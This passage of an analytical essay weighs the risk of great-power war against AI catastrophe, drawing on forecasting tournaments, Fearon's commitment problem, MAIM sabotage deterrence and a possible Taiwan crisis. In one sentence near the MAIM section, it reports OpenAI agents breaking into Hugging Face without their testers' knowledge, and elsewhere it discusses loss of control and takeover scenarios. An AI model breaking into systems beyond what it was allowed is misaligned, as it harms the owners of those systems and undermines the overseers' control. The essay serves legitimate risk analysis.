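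The superforecasters' comparison is more reliable because the same people assessed both dangers. The experts' row compares estimates from 13 nuclear specialists with estimates from about 30 AI specialists, and each group may worry most about its own subject. The experts were also an unusual group. Readers commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger.

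The two dangers also overlap, since some participants thought AI might kill people with nuclear weapons, and such a disaster could count under both headings. The tournament's questions about war covered only nuclear weapons, so a conventional war as deadly as World War II would not appear in the table.

Very small probabilities are hard to elicit. A reader in the same discussion cited a test in which members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. A member of the Institute's staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, but the Institute had not tested them.

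### How the forecasts have fared

The organisers hoped experts and superforecasters would persuade each other, as Astral Codex Ten explains, but few changed their minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four benchmarks, including that contest, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent.

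When the Institute included questions on climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on the short-run questions was also unrelated to people's views on the long-run risks, so these results don't show that the more worried group was right.

The participants' own answers give some reason to revise their forecasts, however. A follow-up survey after the tournament asked how likely extinction from any cause would be by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent on that assumption, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. Since AI has advanced faster than they expected, AGI by 2070 should now seem more likely to them, and so should extinction from AI. Their nuclear forecasts might also have risen, given the wars since 2022.

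Further discussion may not bring the groups together. In 2023, 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it spent two months examining why they disagreed. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 percent, while the worried group's was 20 percent. They disagreed much more about how soon the danger would come than about whether it existed. The sceptics gave AI a 30 percent chance of doing humanity severe damage over the next 1,000 years, and the worried group gave it 40 percent.

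In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 10 percent from AI and 0.1 percent from nuclear war. He defines such a catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone survives. His ratio of 100 to 1 is therefore not directly comparable with the superforecasters' ratio of about 5 to 1 for extinction. Ord reviewed the subject in a 2024 talk and thought the nuclear danger had grown, but he did not publish new figures.

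### Why the ranking can change

War can be more likely than AI to cause mass death but less likely to cause extinction, because few nuclear wars would kill everyone. Dividing the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe gives about one extinction for every 54 nuclear catastrophes, compared with one for every six AI catastrophes. These ratios are rough because each median may come from a different forecaster. A nuclear war ends when the weapons or the will to use them run out, and the survivors can start to rebuild. An AI system with the goal of removing people could keep going and might prevent the survivors from recovering.

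Even by expected deaths alone, either nuclear weapons or AI can rank as the greater danger, depending on how many people die in a catastrophe short of extinction. If each such catastrophe kills 10 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion, the superforecasters' forecasts for 2100 imply about 38 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons and about 46 million from AI. If each kills 25 percent, they imply about 87 million from nuclear weapons and 67 million from AI. Counting the people who would never be born after an extinction puts AI first in both cases.

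The two risks also differ in timing. Nuclear weapons already exist, and the risk of their use is spread over every year from now on. The systems that could cause an AI catastrophe may not exist yet, so the superforecasters in 2022 put almost all the danger after 2030. People who expect superintelligence by 2028 would place much of that danger in the next few years, and war would then no longer be the nearer threat.

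### War first or AI first

People who put war first can point out that great powers have fought many times, that they own about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and that a catastrophe would require no new invention. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists war between great powers among the most important problems to work on as AI advances. It does not claim that war is a greater risk than AI, and few people who have carefully compared the two claim this without qualification.

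After the tournament, the superforecasters were asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet working on these dangers, and they gave the most to nuclear weapons. When they could only add $10,000 to what people already spend, they gave the most to AI. They may have reasoned that governments already spend heavily on preventing nuclear war but much less on preventing an AI catastrophe. This is a good argument for more work on AI safety even if war is the bigger danger.

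Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks the risk of AI catastrophe far above the risk of war. He and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI made with present methods would kill everyone. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international limit, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

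Whether that trade makes sense depends on the risk from AI. If enforcing such a limit carried a 5 percent risk of a nuclear war that would kill five billion people, the expected toll would be 250 million deaths. Among people alive today, enforcement would save more lives than it took only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 3 percentage points. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI this century at 0.38 percent, so by their figures the policy would be reckless. Yudkowsky believes extinction is nearly certain without a limit, and if he is right, it would be reckless not to enforce one.

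Researchers who are less certain than he is have moved closer to his view. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI alignment for more than a decade, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Many leading scientists have avoided ranking the risks of AI and war. The statement that Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed in 2023 called for treating extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

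A low forecast for either danger is a poor reason to drop precautions against it. One reader of Hanania's article suggested that some optimistic AI forecasts assume governments will restrict AI. Nuclear forecasts similarly assume that leaders will keep trying to avoid war. If a government dropped these precautions because of a 2 percent forecast, the forecast would no longer apply.

On the available figures, premise 4 holds for mass death over the next few years if superintelligence does not arrive in that time. It is much weaker for extinction this century, which Ord and both groups in the tournament think AI is much more likely to cause than nuclear war. Even where the premise holds, it supports competing only if competing makes war or domination less likely, and only to the extent that it does.

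## How the AI competition changes the risk of war

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026 by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, argues that racing to superintelligence does not offer a lower risk of war in return for a higher risk of AI catastrophe. A government might reasonably accept that exchange if it were available. The paper argues that a race instead carries three risks at once: the rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the resulting system. Premise 4 gives the danger of war as a reason to compete, but in the paper's account competing can also cause war.

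### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fail is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise restraint, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise later. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now.

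Suppose two states share a territory that yields 10 a year for ten years. A war this year would cost each of them 10 and give the winner the whole territory. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 from fighting. By next year, one state's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent. The remaining nine years will be worth 90, and the rising state could expect 71 from a war, so it won't settle for less. That leaves the declining state with at most 19. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's income, the declining state gets at most 29 by waiting, which is less than the 40 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

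Both states would have done better with a ten-year deal that gave the declining state 45 and the rising state 55. But after the first year the rising state would gain by breaking the deal, and the declining state knows this.

Superintelligence could shift power in this way much faster than earlier technologies did. For example, Chinese intelligence might find that American AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, and expect them to give the United States a decisive military advantage within a year. The American president could promise to leave China alone, but nothing would hold the president or a successor to that promise once the advantage existed. China could demand a stronger guarantee, such as a copy of the system or inspectors with the power to shut it down, but the United States would lose most of its lead by agreeing. If it refused, China would have to act soon or depend on American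 goodwill from then on. American officials who foresaw this might want to strike first. If China were ahead, the roles would be reversed.

### Reasons to doubt that it would happen

Leaders will attack over superintelligence only if they believe it is possible. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them careless about losing control of AI but also less likely to start a war over it. The think tank IAPS, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow American projects closely and to get past their security. But it notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubt may not protect against war for long, since the American and Chinese governments now hold talks on the subject.

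The second doubt is that nuclear weapons could make war too destructive to be worth starting. If war did 60 of damage to each state in the example, instead of 10, the declining state would expect to end up with −10 by fighting and would do better to concede everything and end up with 0. States have bombed the nuclear programmes of countries that did not yet have the bomb, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but no state is known to have started a war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from developing a new weapon. However, a government that expected AI to end its rule for ever might consider conceding everything far worse than 0. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba.

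China might also have better options than an attack. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Beijing could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Destroying American laboratories would then deprive China of the work it hoped to copy. Mueller's paper is one of five in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

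*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), is the most direct study of the question. It considers three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and finds the probability low in absolute terms. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Such a war is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first.

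Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This is plausible, because a state that already has AGI knows it works and may be able to use it in the attack. If they are right, part of the danger comes from the winner after the race is over. The prospect of a ground war in Europe may have helped restrain the United States during its nuclear monopoly, but a state with an AGI monopoly might not face a comparable deterrent.

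### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would change the balance enough to set off his mechanism. In his paper for the same collection, he argues that even superintelligence would probably leave each great power able to destroy the other's cities. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads and destroy them almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all.

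The defender could make this harder with decoys, random movements and command systems that no outside network can reach. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't help the attacker much, because the defender could also deliver a bomb by ship or smuggle it in. Fearon gives the example of North Korea. Its economy is tiny compared with America's, but the United States still cannot safely invade it. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker side that cares more can hold out against a stronger one.

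Some of Fearon's remedies are alarming. If weaker powers hid nuclear bombs in their rivals' cities, they might preserve deterrence, but there would be many more chances for an accident or a theft. Fearon concedes that restoring a weakened deterrent could be dangerous, and that fear of a first strike could matter in an intense crisis. He leaves aside AI systems with aims of their own, saying he has no considered view on them.

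If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI is less dangerous than Aschenbrenner thinks, and states have less reason to race or attack. But war would depend on what leaders believe, as Mueller stresses, and they could fight over an advantage that would never have materialised.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using this fear. They described a situation in which no state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

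*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that relations between the leading AI powers already fit a form of deterrence it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It argues that this threat is credible because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. The paper proposes combining MAIM with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, and with continued economic and military competition. If MAIM worked, it would ease the commitment problem by stopping either side from gaining the advantage that the other fears.

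*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The essay also doubts that either side would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there's no obvious point at which to attack.

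Poor intelligence could lead a government to attack a rival by mistake. Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance of making a bid for superintelligence in a given year. Its opponent's spies would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Only about 16 percent of their alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that was not making a bid.

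Sabotage is also hard to attribute. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face without their testers' knowledge had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for the start of a MAIM campaign. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September could help prevent such a mistake if both sides used it and believed each other.

MAIM also depends on each side's data centres staying vulnerable, but AI companies have good reason to protect theirs against thieves and hackers, and armies have reason to disperse or bury them. Once developers have copied a finished model to many places, bombing the data centre where they trained it achieves little.

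*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled attacks, regardless of who reaches AGI first. Rivals are less tempted to launch an attack that is unlikely to succeed. But resilience costs money and does little to reassure a rival that fears what the protected laboratory is building.

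### Taiwan

The AI rivalry between the United States and China could most easily lead to war over Taiwan, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and Beijing claims the island. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Chip controls may weaken one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan. A war would probably stop TSMC's factories even if they weren't bombed, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. Controls that limit what China can buy from those factories also reduce what it would lose if they stopped. The United States relies on new chips to keep its lead in computing capacity, so a halt in production might hurt it more than China. If Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive, they could see closing the factories as a way to slow the United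 States without attacking its territory.

AI is more likely to affect the timing of a Chinese attack on Taiwan than to supply the motive. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry, and its leaders would want the island even if it made no chips. A war would also cut China off from much of its trade and might bring in the United States, so China would do itself enormous harm just to delay a competitor. AI could still affect when China attacks, for example if its leaders came to believe that AI would soon worsen their chances.

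AI could favour either attackers or defenders in the fighting itself. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack, but he expects AI to favour defenders on balance, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. An invasion fleet crossing the roughly 130 kilometres of the Taiwan Strait would be very exposed. This would somewhat reduce the risk of war if both sides believed it beforehand. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that European generals in 1914 thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and that trench warfare proved them wrong. It finds a similar belief today that AI favours the attacker.

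### Misjudgement, and the case for speed

A race could also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Outsiders can't count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, so both sides may enter a crisis expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues add that one side may already have been hacked without knowing it. They also worry that a weaker power might let machines decide on nuclear launches, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automation.

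AI Frontiers argues that that last fear is exaggerated because no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life. It also reports that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none about nuclear decisions, though secret projects would presumably not be among them. It sees a greater danger in weapons that leave people less time to think. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to respond to a missile attack, and AI Frontiers expects manoeuvring hypersonic weapons to cut this to under ten. That may overstate the change for the largest powers, whose satellites can detect the heat of a launch, but a manoeuvring weapon's target would still stay unclear for longer.

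Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, accepts that uncertainty is dangerous and for that reason thinks faster development could make war less likely. In her contribution to Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the worst period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close a rival is to building it or what that rival intends. Shortening that period would give states less time to misjudge each other. AGI might then help them predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. She imagines governments running separate simulations under shared rules, so that they at least agree on the likely consequences of a move.

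Her argument depends on moderate openness, with governments able to observe test results and the scale of training, but a race encourages secrecy. Her Cold War precedent also supports openness more than speed. She describes 1945 to 1962 as a time of deep uncertainty that produced repeated crises. Building bombs faster had not settled whether the Soviet Union led in missiles, but American satellites began photographing Soviet missile sites in 1960 and soon showed that it did not.

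Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so hurrying could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, hurrying would remove little uncertainty and leave less time for safety tests. He expects competitors to cut corners and thinks this will probably lead to an international crisis.

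### Bargains that AI could enforce

AI might eventually solve the commitment problem it creates. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could allow countries to make binding commitments. For instance, two governments might agree to put their largest data centres under a system that both had inspected and that would shut down any run above an agreed size. In the earlier example, such a system would let the rising state guarantee its rival 45, so the rival would have no reason to attack.

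Both sides would have to be sure that the system contained no hidden loyalty, which is especially hard when one of them is better at AI. The system would also have to be in place before power shifted. If enforcing such a bargain requires superintelligence, the leading state will already hold the advantage by the time it can offer the guarantee, and the dangerous period will come first. Simpler devices, such as chips with built-in limits, could be ready earlier but would guarantee less.

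If governments could use AI to make binding promises, they could also use it to make binding threats. A government that programmed a system to retaliate automatically could bargain harder, but it could not call off the retaliation if the system responded to a false alarm.

### What a war would do to the risk from AI

A war between the United States and China would probably push both governments to deploy AI before they understood it. AI Frontiers reports that American forces used AI to help strike more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. A commander fighting an equal opponent would be much less willing to wait a month for a safety test. War would also end joint research, and secrecy would keep outside scientists from finding mistakes.

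Wartime projects can continue after their original purpose is gone. Fear of a German bomb led to the Manhattan Project, but when it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had no bomb, only one of the project's scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience.

A war over Taiwan could delay dangerous AI by stopping most new production of advanced chips. But chips already in data centres would keep working for years, and better training methods would let developers keep improving their models on them. Armies would probably have first claim on those chips. A delay reduces the danger only if people use the time to make AI safer, and two countries at war would have other priorities.

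The net effect of a great-power war on the risk of AI catastrophe is uncertain, but changing the chance of war affects that risk less than one might expect. Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 5 percent if the great powers stay at peace and 15 percent if they fight. If the chance of war is 10 percent, the overall risk is 6 percent, and doubling the chance of war raises it to 7 percent. If war would instead cut the risk to 2 percent by destroying chip factories, doubling the chance of war would lower the overall risk only from 4.7 to 4.4 percent, a very small benefit for adding 10 percentage points to the chance of a great-power war.

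### Trading one danger for another

Premise 4 weighs war and domination together against AI catastrophe, but racing may well reduce the chance of domination while making war more likely. A defender of the race can reply that weakness also makes an attack more likely. If the United States stopped alone and China pulled ahead, Beijing might be more willing to invade Taiwan, while a clear American lead might deter an invasion.

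Which effect is larger depends on how powerful people think AI will be. If it is one military technology among many, a lead should deter war about as well as other kinds of military strength do, and an opponent can tolerate being behind. If governments expect AI to decide the rivalry permanently, a lead gives the opponent a reason to attack, as Katzke and Futerman argue. The premise therefore supports staying strong in general better than it supports racing to superintelligence.

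Some measures could reduce the danger from AI without making war more likely. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem, even without an agreement, because no country gains when its rival loses control of an AI system. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also recommend including more Chinese experts in existing international forums on AI safety. They are less confident that a ban on superintelligence would last, because better methods will eventually let people build it on ordinary hardware.

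The comparison with nuclear locks is imperfect because a method that makes an AI system obey its owner can also make the system more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Washington would therefore have to choose carefully what to share. But some results, such as a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its developers, would probably help China avoid an accident far more than they would help it win a war.

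Suppose that racing raises the risk of AI catastrophe from 5 to 10 percent, lowers the risk of domination by 6 percentage points and raises the risk of war by 3. If all three outcomes were equally bad, racing would do harm overall, because the sum of the risks would rise by 2 points. If racing left the risk of war unchanged, the sum would fall by 1 point. These figures are invented, but anyone who uses premise 4 to justify racing needs an estimate of how racing changes the risk of war, and Cowen and Aschenbrenner don't give one.
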